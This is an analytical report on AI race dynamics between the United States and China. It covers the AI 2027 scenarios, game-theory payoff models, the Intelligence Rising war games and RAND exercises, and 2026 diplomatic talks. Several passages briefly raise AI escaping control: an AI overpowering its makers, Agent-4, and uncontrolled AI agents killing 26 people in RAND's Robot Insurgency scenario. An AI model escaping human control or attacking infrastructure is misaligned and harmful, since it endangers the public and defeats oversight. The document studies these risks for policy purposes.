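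The date depends heavily on numbers that nobody has measured well. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would bring the date forward to November 2027, but people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them. A METR study found a speed-up of as little as 1.04 times. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part, but starting from 1.04 would push the date back to 2030.

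FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the original timeline, expected superhuman coding to take about three times as long as the other forecasters did. It also argued that commercial success could matter more to a company than winning the race, noting that OpenAI was talking more about consumer revenue. The AI 2027 team now uses revenue as one of three ways to predict automation, because revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point gain on an index of AI capability. This does not fully answer the objection, because a company can raise revenue by giving customers chips that its researchers would otherwise use, which slows automation.

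The model behind AI 2027 now accounts for the time it takes to train a new AI before a better algorithm is of any use, which makes a very fast takeoff less likely. In the race ending, only nine months separate superhuman coding from superintelligence. If that period lasted several years, each off-ramp in the table would stay open longer, and a committee would have time to wait for better evidence. The forecast dates are also conditional on nobody deliberately slowing AI down, so a government cannot use them to estimate how much time it would gain by doing so.

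### A small cast

Other countries have almost no effect on the plot. America's allies learn about Agent-4 from a newspaper. European leaders hold summits, and Russia hints at countermeasures. Taiwan makes more than 80% of the AI chips that American companies use, but it appears only as a supplier and a place that China might invade.

Race scenarios commonly leave these countries out, which makes sense if the superpowers can replace foreign chips within a few years, as Amadori and colleagues expect. But *AI 2027* runs from Agent-1 to the committee's vote in under two years, so the chip-making countries would still have their leverage at the time of the vote. They could delay new data centres, though not switch off existing ones, and the president could not simply overrule them as he does OpenBrain's American rivals. Nuclear-armed states might do more than hint if they expected to end up at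 the mercy of a foreign superintelligence.

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a follow-up published by the AI Futures Project in January 2026, includes more companies and AI systems than AI 2027 but no more governments. An accident in an intensive care unit alarms the public and officials earlier than in the original scenario. When a reader asked why other countries would sign the treaty at the end, Steven Veld, who wrote the follow-up, replied that they would otherwise face war or a powerless future, and that superhuman AI systems would all be urging them to accept. He thought an attack on Taiwan was plausible and had considered writing a separate scenario about it.

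A different criticism of the slowdown ending is that it saves humanity by giving control of superintelligence to a committee of at most 20 people. As safeguards, the members can read one another's conversations with the AI, and they give both parties equal access to it during the 2028 election. AI 2027 does not claim that this would last. It treats two outcomes as plausible: a split committee might have to share power with Congress, or its members might use the AI to end democracy. It describes the ending as a best guess at how people could muddle through, and adds that OpenAI and Anthropic seem to be aiming for something like it.

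Their fuller reply is a third scenario, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which was published in July 2026 as a recommendation and is also known as Plan A. In it, action by the American and Chinese governments would delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, describes a verified agreement between the two countries to ban runaway intelligence explosions, followed by about ten years of work on safety. Even so, the economy would roughly double every year, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans would have paid work. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also requires more openness from AI companies and spreads power among more companies and countries.

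Alexander calls Plan A a wish list in *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Its central step is a deal that the characters in *AI 2027* reject in August 2027 and again in both endings, so the plan depends on leaders who will negotiate while they still think they are winning. Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios.

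## When restraint serves a country's own interest: the game-theory models

In *AI 2027*, American officials reject Chinese overtures on arms control because they would rather extend their lead. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can test whether such a refusal serves a country's own interest. Its models of the AI race leave out nearly all of the scenario's detail. In these models, two countries each choose between racing and holding back, and a number called a payoff measures how much a country values each outcome.

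### How risk changes the game

The table gives one country's payoffs in an invented example. The rival's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The rival holds back | The rival races |
|---|---|---|
| The country holds back | 4 | 0 |
| The country races | 5 | 1 |

The country gets one point more by racing, whatever the rival does. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and get 1 point each, although they would have got 4 each by holding back. This is called a prisoner's dilemma, after a story about two suspects who each do better by betraying the other. Promises do not help, because each side does best by breaking its promise while the other keeps it.

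Now suppose a country racing alone has a 40% chance of losing control of its AI and getting nothing. Its expected payoff falls from 5 to 3. A country still does better by racing if its rival races (1 versus 0), but it now does better by holding back if its rival holds back (4 versus 3). This is a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, because neither country gains by changing course alone.

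A country's best choice then depends on how likely it thinks its rival is to hold back. If that probability is *p*, the expected payoff is 4*p* from restraint and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and above that restraint is better. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is better whatever the value of *p*.

A country that holds back alone loses 1 compared with racing too (call this *L*), and one that joins its rival's restraint gains 1 compared with racing alone (call this *G*). The trust it needs in order to hold back is *L* / (*L* + *G*), which gives the 50%. An agreement is therefore easier to reach if being cheated does less harm or if cheating brings less benefit.

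### RAND's model: a prize against a shared danger

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) of RAND replace the invented payoffs with a few quantities that governments could argue about. In their model, each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less attention to reducing risk. Exactly one country develops AGI first and receives *A*. The other receives a smaller amount, *B*, from using the technology later.

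At equal pace, each country has a 50% chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which covers loss of control, misuse and war. Accelerating against a slower rival is therefore worth

(0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

before subtracting *c*. If this gain is larger than *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is smaller, they are in a trust dilemma. Say *A* is 10, *B* is 2 and *x* is 25%, so that the gain is 2. A shared cost of 1 then produces a prisoner's dilemma and a shared cost of 3 a trust dilemma. The trust a country needs is the gain divided by *c*, which in the second case is two-thirds.

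A country in this model never does better by holding back alone, however large *c* becomes. The model assumes that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, so a country whose rival accelerates faces the full danger anyway and might as well compete for the prize. Abraham and colleagues say future work could change this assumption. If a second racer added more than 2 to the shared cost in the example, holding back alone would be the better choice.

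AGI takes years to develop, so the RAND model also has a version in which the countries choose again every round. AGI fails to arrive in a given round with probability *p*, and in the meantime both countries earn money from ordinary AI. Each can threaten to accelerate for good as soon as the other does. A cheat then benefits only if AGI arrives before the rival responds. Leaving the interim earnings aside, restraint holds if

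*c* > (1 − *p*) × (0.5 − *x*) × (*A* − *B*)

With a shared cost of 1 and a gain of 2, the one-shot game is a prisoner's dilemma. In the repeated game, restraint holds as long as AGI is less than 50% likely to arrive within a round, which is in effect the time a country needs to notice cheating and react. If AGI is still far off, restraint also holds if both countries earn more in the meantime when both go slowly than when both rush.

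The model keeps *p* constant, but in a real race AGI would probably become more likely with each round. If both sides knew when restraint was bound to collapse, neither would have anything to lose by cheating just before then. Knowing that, neither would hold back in the round before, and so on back to the present. The same result holds for any prisoner's dilemma with a known last round. An agreement that depends on the threat of retaliation therefore needs faster detection of cheating as AGI comes closer.

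### The case against racing on its own terms

*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, accepts two premises held by people who want the United States to race: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about their country's survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that the same premises make racing extremely dangerous.

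Like Rendall and colleagues, they warn of a preventive attack, loss of control and dictatorship at home. An AI strong enough to defeat any army could also overpower its makers. It could get ahead of every competitor only through a very sudden jump in capability, which would leave little time to learn how to control it. Secrecy would not solve the problem, because a rival that can spy will steal the research and keep up, while a rival that can't spy has more reason to use force.

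Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs are 10 for mutual restraint, 1 for mutual racing, 2 for racing alone and 0 for holding back alone. (Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the last two numbers, but their argument only works with the order given here.) With these payoffs, a country should hold back if there is at least a one-in-nine chance (about 11%) that its rival will too. They conclude that verification, or checking that the other side keeps an agreement, would not have to be close to perfect.

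The low figure depends mainly on the payoff for racing alone. Katzke and Futerman write that a country needs less trust as mutual restraint becomes more attractive compared with mutual racing, but this holds only if the payoff for racing alone does not rise too. If racing alone were worth 9 instead of 2, mutual restraint would still be worth ten times as much as mutual racing, yet the trust needed would rise from 11% to 50%. The argument therefore depends on how likely a lone racer is to suffer an attack, lose control of its AI or lose its democracy.

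One of their examples is much less encouraging. Suppose the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that cares only about national survival considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction, so it builds. If the danger of war is left out, it would hold back only if it thought China was at least 90% likely to hold back too.

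### When catastrophe is worse than defeat

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) drops the idea that defeat is as bad as extinction. In its model of a moratorium, a safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage, so the loser gets nothing when *W* = 1. Both sides lose *C* in a catastrophe, and *C* can be larger than 1. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced, a figure taken from surveys of AI experts, and zero if the winner paused.

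The leader's chance of winning at equal pace is 1 / (1 + *e*^(−Δ/σ)), where Δ is the size of its lead and σ is uncertainty. The larger σ is, the less a given lead matters. A country whose own chance of winning at equal pace is *P* will join its rival's pause if

*C* ≥ (*W* / 0.15) × (1 − *e*^(−0.15/σ)) × (1 − *P*) − 1

Pausing while the rival races usually requires a higher *C*:

*C* ≥ (0.85*W* / 0.15) × (*e*^(0.15/σ) − 1) × (1 − *P*) − 1

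The next table applies these formulas to a winner-takes-all race (*W* = 1) with σ at 0.1.

| Leader's chance at equal pace | Leader joins a pause if *C* is at least | Laggard joins a pause if *C* is at least | Leader pauses alone if *C* is at least | Laggard pauses alone if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 75% | 0.3 | 2.9 | 3.9 | 13.8 |
| 95% | 0 | 3.9 | 0 | 17.7 |

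If neither country has a lead, both race when *C* is below 1.6, and each pauses whatever the other does when *C* is above 8.9. Between those values they are in a trust dilemma. If one country has a very large lead, they face a different problem, which Roussel and colleagues call Subversion. The leader can pause because it will probably win anyway, but the laggard races unless *C* is at least 3.9, because racing raises its chance of winning from 5% to about 19%.

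In *AI 2027*, the laggard wants a treaty and the leader refuses. The moratorium model differs because a pause there makes AI completely safe, but one country still wins afterwards and the other may still get nothing. The laggard therefore gives up its best chance of winning and gets only safety in return. If the two sides also agreed to share the benefits, so that *W* fell to 0.7, countries with equal chances would join a pause at a *C* of 0.8 instead of 1.6. Doubling σ has about the same effect.

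The same difference explains why the models give different results for governments that fear defeat as much as extinction. In a winner-takes-all race, such a government would set *C* at 0 and would race if neither side had a lead. In *The Manhattan Trap*, it can still prefer restraint, because mutual restraint means that nobody builds superintelligence. In RAND's model, as in the winner-takes-all race, somebody always reaches AGI. A treaty that sets only when to pause therefore doesn't settle the laggard's main concern, who will own the technology when the pause ends.

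Because their result depends heavily on *C*, Roussel and colleagues look for signs that people take the danger more seriously. They cite a 2023 open letter signed by more than 30,000 people, the declaration by 28 countries at Britain's AI safety summit that November, and the safety institutes that governments set up afterwards. These show concern, but not that any leader considers a catastrophe at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

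### When research accumulates

In a one-shot game, each side chooses once. In RAND's repeated game, they choose again each round, but every round starts from the same position. Real research accumulates, and a country that pauses keeps what it has learned. A dynamic model includes how much each side knows, so it can show how the gap in knowledge changes what each would accept.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, uses such a model to study a bargain in which the laggard gives up the most dangerous line of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. The paper's precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries that renounced nuclear weapons received help with civilian nuclear power.

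Sharing knowledge would work better than paying the laggard, because it keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race, which gives the leader a continuing reason to keep its word. After a single large payment, the laggard could start racing again. If the leader paid in instalments, it would stop paying once it was too far ahead to catch, and the laggard would foresee this and refuse the deal.

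Stafford and Trager find that when the prize for coming first is high, rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too small nor too large. A laggard too far behind can no longer compel the leader to make a deal, so this off-ramp may close well before anyone has a decisive advantage. It also requires the leader to help its rival keep up, which few politicians who talk of winning a race would find easy to defend.

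*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers who can advance their AI at any speed up to a maximum, while safety research advances at a fixed fraction *g* of that maximum. There is no danger until the most capable AI gets ahead of safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both developers' profits becomes possible, and the wider the gap, the more likely it is. Fudenberg and Koh wrote the model for companies but think it might also apply to the United States and China.

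Restraint here means pacing, where both developers advance exactly as fast as safety research does. In the conditions below, α is how strongly a developer's own progress raises its profits, β is how strongly its rival's progress lowers them, and λ is the danger of racing, expressed as a single rate of disaster. Pacing can hold once λ reaches (1 − *g*)(α − β), and racing remains stable until λ exceeds (1 − *g*)α. Between these limits, the developers can end up either pacing or racing, as in a trust dilemma.

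When α is 2, β is 1 and safety research moves at half the maximum speed, the limits are 0.5 and 1. At 90% of the maximum speed, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, because a developer that keeps pace with safety research gives up much less growth. Funding safety research can therefore make restraint easier to sustain, and a company, a government or a middle power can fund it without anyone else's agreement. Even then, two developers who expect each other to race may still race.

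### The argument for speed

The models assume that both sides know the payoffs, and most also assume that both know where they stand. Sarah Kreps, who argues for a faster and more open race in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, starts from uncertainty about both. She builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma. A state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is for defence or attack assumes the worst and arms itself, which alarms the rival. Striking early can then look safer than waiting. Her example is the period from 1945 to 1962, when Washington and Moscow knew little about each other's capabilities and intentions and went through repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

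AI makes such guessing harder because progress lies in data, code and private computing clusters, and because companies do much of the leading work on timetables that may differ from their governments'. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, though systems with some of its abilities may arrive sooner. At that pace, governments would have to guess for decades, and they could make a fatal mistake in any crisis.

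She also expects AGI to calm crises. Governments could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how much sanctions would damage their own economy. She imagines governments and companies building separate forecasting systems that use common testing methods but keep their inner workings private. If rival systems made similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

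Kreps warns that leaders might treat a forecast as neutral truth and that small errors could build up over a chain of decisions, so she wants armed forces to find such failures early and agree on how to respond. She also concedes that openness is a prisoner's dilemma, because a state that reveals its progress may suffer if its rival does not do the same. She therefore proposes that countries open up gradually, letting others see test results, energy use and the scale of training without admitting inspectors or publishing their code.

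RAND's repeated game suggests that openness and speed have opposite effects on restraint. Openness shortens each round by helping countries catch cheating sooner. Speed makes AGI more likely to arrive within a round, before the other country can retaliate. A faster race would therefore need better monitoring to keep restraint equally stable.

More openness does not always make restraint more likely. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two developers, each of which can stop for good but suspects the other may be too reckless ever to stop. Each finds out only after a delay that the other has stopped. If the delay is long, both may stop at an agreed moment, because waiting for proof is too dangerous. If it is somewhat shorter, each prefers to continue until it sees the other stop, so neither stops. If it is very short, stopping first becomes worthwhile, because a rival that isn't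 reckless will soon follow.

In one of their examples, racing carries about a 63% chance of disaster per unit of time, and each developer thinks the other is only about 8% likely to be sensible. Stopping together is possible when the average delay is longer than about 2.3 units, and a developer benefits from stopping first when it is shorter than about 0.56. Between those values, both race until disaster. Nobody knows how long the delay would be under the partial openness that Kreps proposes. Roussel and colleagues also expect restraint to be easier when neither side is sure who is ahead.

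Kreps's case for speed also depends on how long the period of guessing would otherwise last. Miles Brundage, writing in the same collection, predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, the period will be short anyway, and further acceleration would shorten it only a little. Her case for openness is stronger, especially where the two sides will race whatever happens and openness might at least prevent a panicked attack.

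### What the models leave out

In most of these models, both countries have the same estimate of the danger. If their estimates differ, one optimistic government is enough to start a race. In the example at the start of this section, racing alone benefits a country unless the chance of losing control is above 20%. A government that puts the chance at 10% will race whatever its rival does. A rival that puts it at 40% would prefer mutual restraint, but it should race too if it knows the other government is more optimistic. AI companies hold much of the evidence about this risk, so what they disclose affects whether governments think restraint is in their interest.

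Two governments can agree that superintelligence is dangerous and still race to build it if each thinks its own would be safer than the other's. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes this "Saviour's Trap", which can come from different beliefs about the risk or different levels of investment in safety research. The more a country trusts its own safety work, the more reason it has to build superintelligence first.

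Rival companies make restraint harder. RAND's model assumes that each government sets the pace for its companies. Suppose instead that several developers act independently, each is 90% likely to hold back, and one developer racing is enough to cancel the benefit of everyone else's restraint. With one rival, the 90% chance is far above the 50% at which restraint becomes the better choice in the example. With seven rivals, the chance that all hold back falls to 48%, so racing becomes the better choice even though each rival would probably hold back. A national law that binds every company in a country would reduce the number of independent players again.

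Countries are not single players either. Roussel and colleagues note that America's four-year presidential election cycle rewards short-term decisions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, patience makes pacing more attractive because much of the danger comes late in a race. A president close to leaving office has less reason to be patient. Decision-makers may also gain from an outcome that harms their country. If superintelligence would let a small group rule without opposition, the loss of democracy would harm the nation but perhaps not that group.

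The models leave out third countries, some of which could change the payoffs. For instance, a country that supplies chips or chip-making equipment could reduce how much speed a racer gains by accelerating. In RAND's model, a smaller gain makes a prisoner's dilemma less likely.

All these models also assume that leaders work out their payoffs and act on them. War games, which put people in the leaders' place, are one way to test that assumption.

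## How people play the race: the Intelligence Rising war game

Intelligence Rising is a role-playing game about the race to advanced AI, in which players act as the leaders of governments and technology companies. It grew out of exercises that researchers in Oxford and Cambridge began in 2017. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. The players bargained, bluffed and ran out of time, all things that the payoff models mostly leave out.

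### The rules

Players usually form four teams of two or three. Two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and the other two play an American company, such as Alphabet or Microsoft, and a Chinese one, such as Tencent or Baidu. A game takes four to five hours, according to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025).

Each turn covers two years. After negotiating, every team takes up to two actions of its own invention, such as proposing a treaty or launching a cyberattack. It also divides its research capacity among AI projects. Teams choose without knowing what the others will do that turn, and they can keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decides what happens, using dice and each team's scores for budget, military power, cyber power and diplomatic influence.

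Research moves up through four levels of technology. The highest, "radically transformative AI", would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Along the way, new AI products cause problems such as disinformation and unemployment, which lower a global stability score unless a team deals with them.

A team that reaches the top level rolls dice to find out whether its AI is safe, and earlier safety research improves its odds. If several teams deploy such AI, each rolls separately, and one failure causes a bad ending. If each AI had an 80% chance of being safe (an invented figure), the game would end well 64% of the time with two deployments, but only 51% with three. But in RAND's payoff model, a second reckless project adds no danger.

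Existing groups arranged 38 of the games for their members. These groups included university courses, think tanks, student societies, four AI companies and two insurers. The other five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on risks from AI. In at least ten games, most players already worked in AI development or governance, and in 15 more, most were training to do so. Twenty-one games took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China.

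### How often players raced, cheated and fought

Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe most patterns in words rather than numbers. The facilitators filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the frequencies below are based largely on memory.

| What happened | How often |
|---|---|
| Companies raced each other when all research was public | Almost always |
| At least one team championed AI safety | Almost every game |
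| Governments raced through companies that they funded or backed | Most games |
| Teams behaved well in public and broke the rules in secret | Most games |
| Governments raced each other directly, often by trying to nationalise companies | A large minority of games |
| The runner-up attacked the leader to stop it from reaching the top level | "Quite a few" games |
| China seized Taiwan's leading chip factories | About a third of the most recent games |
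| A state used nuclear weapons | A few games |
| Teams agreed to slow down or to build the most advanced AI together | A few games, usually with at least one team breaking the agreement |
| A team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of imminent safety concerns | No game |

The last row is the most striking because the facilitator offered the deploying team a delay in almost every game. Players who ran companies spent a lot of time persuading both governments that safety mattered, then cut corners on safety near the end of the game. They were reluctant to pay for safety research unless others did too.

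Players on the Chinese government and company teams tended to sit at the same table and plan together, although nobody had told them to. American companies more often acted without their government's knowledge or bargained with it, for instance by developing autonomous weapons in return for resources. When the US government partnered with a company late in the game, the company often kept final control over deployment. Contrary to what Amadori and colleagues expect, American companies often kept the option of slowing down until the last turn, though they did not use it.

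Wars usually began when one side learned that the other was about to deploy the most advanced AI. Without an agreement to protect its independence afterwards, the runner-up saw deployment as a threat to its existence. It feared this even when the leader had done thorough safety work, because an AI that reliably obeys a rival is still frightening. A team that had led for hours might also discover on the last turn that a rival had stolen a copy of its research.

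Building up cyber power in secret seemed to cause more instability than building up armed forces, perhaps because everyone could see the armed forces. Seizing or blockading Taiwan's chip industry slowed Western companies but did not end the race.

### A typical game, turn by turn

The following sequence combines these patterns and does not describe any single game.

In the first two turns, nobody is close to the most advanced AI, so the teams would give up little by limiting research. Agreements are also easier to reach when cooperation starts early, as *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (Avin, Gruetzemacher and Fox, 2019) reports from a previous version of the game. But the companies hire researchers, and most government players use their two actions to pursue national advantage, for example by hacking, or to deal with problems that AI has already caused.

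By the middle of the game, the companies are warning both governments about safety, and American companies may set up a joint safety organisation. There is still time to negotiate a treaty with inspections. The facilitator makes cheating harder if the teams have worked on verification, but teams rarely prioritise audits.

Every second turn, the facilitator rolls dice to decide an American election, which can undo whatever the teams have agreed. When the presidency passes from a Democrat to a Republican, the new president usually abandons the previous strategy, and other teams stop trusting American promises. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that race conditions are very sensitive to changes of power in the United States. The games are weak evidence for this, however, because the effect depends on how players imagine a Republican president, and even American players were bad at switching parties.

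By the fourth turn, global stability may have fallen from 7 out of 10 to 2 or 3. The leading company is nearing the top level and hurries to complete the safety research it has skipped. China nationalises its company, while Washington seeks a partnership with its own. The two governments may negotiate seriously, but they have little time and usually fail to find terms that suit both. If they sign a treaty, the facilitator asks each team in secret whether it will comply.

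Some teams stopped before the top level to check that their AI was safe. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that this often led to better outcomes, though they suspect real leaders would be less cautious. No team waited once it could deploy. By then, a team that held back risked losing to a rival that deployed first, stole its research or attacked. A pause agreed a turn earlier would have applied to its rivals too.

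On the last turn, several teams often reach the top level together, unless one of them attacks first. Occasionally a team builds overwhelming cyber power and wins before anyone reaches that level. Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not count how many games ended well. The best endings followed years of trust-building and a treaty with strict verification, and even then the players usually had to roll for safety.

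As they watched people play, the three facilitators became more worried about a war over AI. They also became more willing to accept a Chinese victory if an agreement protected the independence of Western states, but they could not say how to stop the winner from breaking the agreement.

### RAND's exercises with American officials

RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises are shorter and start in the middle of a crisis. Ten to 16 people discuss it for two hours, usually playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. Rich Girven, who works on the project, said that by late 2025 RAND had run 52 sessions using nine scenarios, to prepare for crises rather than predict them. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of sessions in the hundreds.

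*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six sessions about a race with China. Participants first learn that Beijing has decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announces that it has crossed a threshold it considers AGI and asks for government support.

Participants who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive responses, which would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. Those who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of America's lead for an understanding with China. In Intelligence Rising, the same belief led the runner-up to attack.

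In both exercises, governments also depended on companies for the information they needed to make these decisions. Officials in Two Moonshots had to judge whether the company had AGI while it was asking them for help. Players in Intelligence Rising were often still writing rules for the last generation of AI when the next one arrived. Gruetzemacher and colleagues recommend that governments form their own technical view, independent of company lobbying. Officials who cannot verify a company's claim may abandon restraint because of a breakthrough that never happened.

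A different RAND scenario suggests that they also need to know who is attacking them. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried it out.

During that week, participants faced incompatible choices. If China was behind the attack, they would have treated it as an act of war and prepared for a conflict over Taiwan. If uncontrolled AI was responsible, they would have needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing set up in advance for such an emergency. Hurried talks at the end of Intelligence Rising usually failed, which also supports preparing early, although an emergency channel is much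 easier to agree on than a treaty to slow the race.

RAND's participants, who included serving officials and former deputy secretaries, knew more about government than most Intelligence Rising players. But nobody in RAND's sessions played China, so participants who recommended an understanding with Beijing could not find out whether it would accept one. In Intelligence Rising someone does play China, but that player is usually a Westerner guessing how Beijing would respond.

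### How much the method shapes the results

Some evidence suggests that acting out a conflict helps people predict it. Avin and colleagues cite research by Green, Graefe and Armstrong, who found that both experts and novices were bad at forecasting decisions in conflicts when they simply imagined themselves in someone else's position. Groups that played the roles and interacted did much better. Those researchers could compare the forecasts with what happened, which nobody can yet do for the end of an AI race.

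Many Intelligence Rising players cared about AI safety and raced anyway. Their task was to act as they thought a government or company would, so a player who cut corners as Alphabet may only have shown what people worried about AI expect of Alphabet, and not that racing is hard to avoid even for people who fear it. China behaved more predictably than the United States in the games and took safety at least as seriously, but for the same reason this finding is mainly evidence of how Europeans and Americans imagine China.

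In July 2026, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, tried another way of representing the Chinese government. In its *Red Kraken* exercise, members of Congress from both parties played the US government against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. This opponent depends less on American players' assumptions, but past hacking is a poor guide to whether China's leaders would accept a pause.

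The three facilitators of Intelligence Rising helped design the game, decided what happened when players invented an action, and wrote the paper about it with a fourth author. They also compared notes between games, so their accounts are not independent.

Some results follow partly from the rules. Nationalising an American company requires extra dice rolls to represent opposition in Congress or the courts, which helps explain why China's government and companies coordinate more easily. The facilitator also asks each team in secret whether it will keep a treaty, which reminds players that they can cheat. Government players struggled to invent effective regulation, but the paper leaves out games that used a "policy tree", a 2023 addition based on research into governing advanced AI. Players might have done better with the options it offered.

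The designers made AI advance faster in the game than they expected it to in reality, partly to make the game more dramatic. Through 2024, this pace proved more realistic than they had intended.

They also left out other countries. In early versions, teams without advanced AI research, or direct authority over it, had few useful actions and rarely changed the outcome. Most countries may have as little influence in reality, but the game is a poor test of how much chip-industry suppliers such as the Netherlands and South Korea could have. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in which senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France played cabinet members facing an AI crisis. Those exercises were meant to prepare officials for emerging risks, not to test whether their countries could slow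 a US–China race.

Finally, players lose nothing real if the game ends in catastrophe. They came to see how the story turns out, and waiting for more safety tests is a dull ending. A session also has a known last turn, which undermines cooperation just as it does in the payoff models. Real leaders would have more to fear from a catastrophe, which might make them more careful, but they would also have more to lose if a rival won. The players' unanimous refusal to delay is therefore weak evidence that a real company or government would refuse too.

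Changing one rule at a time would help to separate the effects of the players' choices from those of the designers' choices. Smith and colleagues suggest a similar variation on Robot Insurgency, in which future participants might be able to trace the cyberattack quickly. For Intelligence Rising, an obvious change would be to let all the teams win together if they stop before the top level.

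## Talks between Washington and Beijing: the 2026 dialogue and incident channel

In September 2026 the American and Chinese governments agreed to create a dialogue about AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The groups in RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise had wanted something similar, a back channel to Beijing, before any emergency, and players in Intelligence Rising usually left serious negotiation until it was too late. Neither government has agreed to slow down. The immediate purpose is to keep an accident from becoming a crisis, although some analysts hope the talks will also make it easier to agree later on the pace of development.

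### From nuclear weapons to AI incidents

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. R. David Edelman describes the background in Brookings' *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?* Around 2020, defence officials in each capital suspected the other side of putting AI in or near nuclear command. Official contact was poor, and Beijing had long avoided detailed discussion of its nuclear posture. People outside government kept unofficial talks going under US presidents of both parties, and diplomats eventually turned them into a public pledge.

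The pledge covers only one decision, which neither leader was likely to hand to a machine, and neither country can verify the other's compliance. In the same collection, Patricia Kim writes that implementation and verification will matter far more than rhetoric. Still, the statement made it harder for either side to base its plans on the worst rumour about the other.

The official results of Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 did not include AI. The two countries set up a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) lists aircraft, beef and rare earths but not AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* called the boards a management device that left out AI and other hard questions. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) was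 more hopeful, arguing that the summit had helped bring AI into a more pragmatic strategic dialogue.

By September both sides had shown what they wanted from such a dialogue. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) discusses a China Central Television post that many observers read as Beijing's conditions. The post called for a distinction between genuine security threats and technological competition, and for proof that any rules would bind American companies too. Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and suggested that AI companies in both countries police themselves and share information.

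Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September, according to *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (China Daily, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports.

Xi visited Washington later that week, and each government published its own summary of what they had agreed. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reproduces the American one. The passages on AI are a few sentences long and nearly identical. Both provide for a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for incidents. They differ slightly on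 the timing of the next exchange, which the White House promised by November and Beijing promised for November. The White House also wrote that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that Beijing said only that it respected the American wording.

### What November added

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he wanted the dialogue to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also mentioned the direct channel for serious incidents but did not say whether it was working yet, as the American broadcaster VOA pointed out in *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026).

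Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and discussed AI. Bessent travelled with Trump, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised November exchange as a separate session. Press accounts of the summit do not mention such a session, an exchange of testing methods or the opening of the channel.

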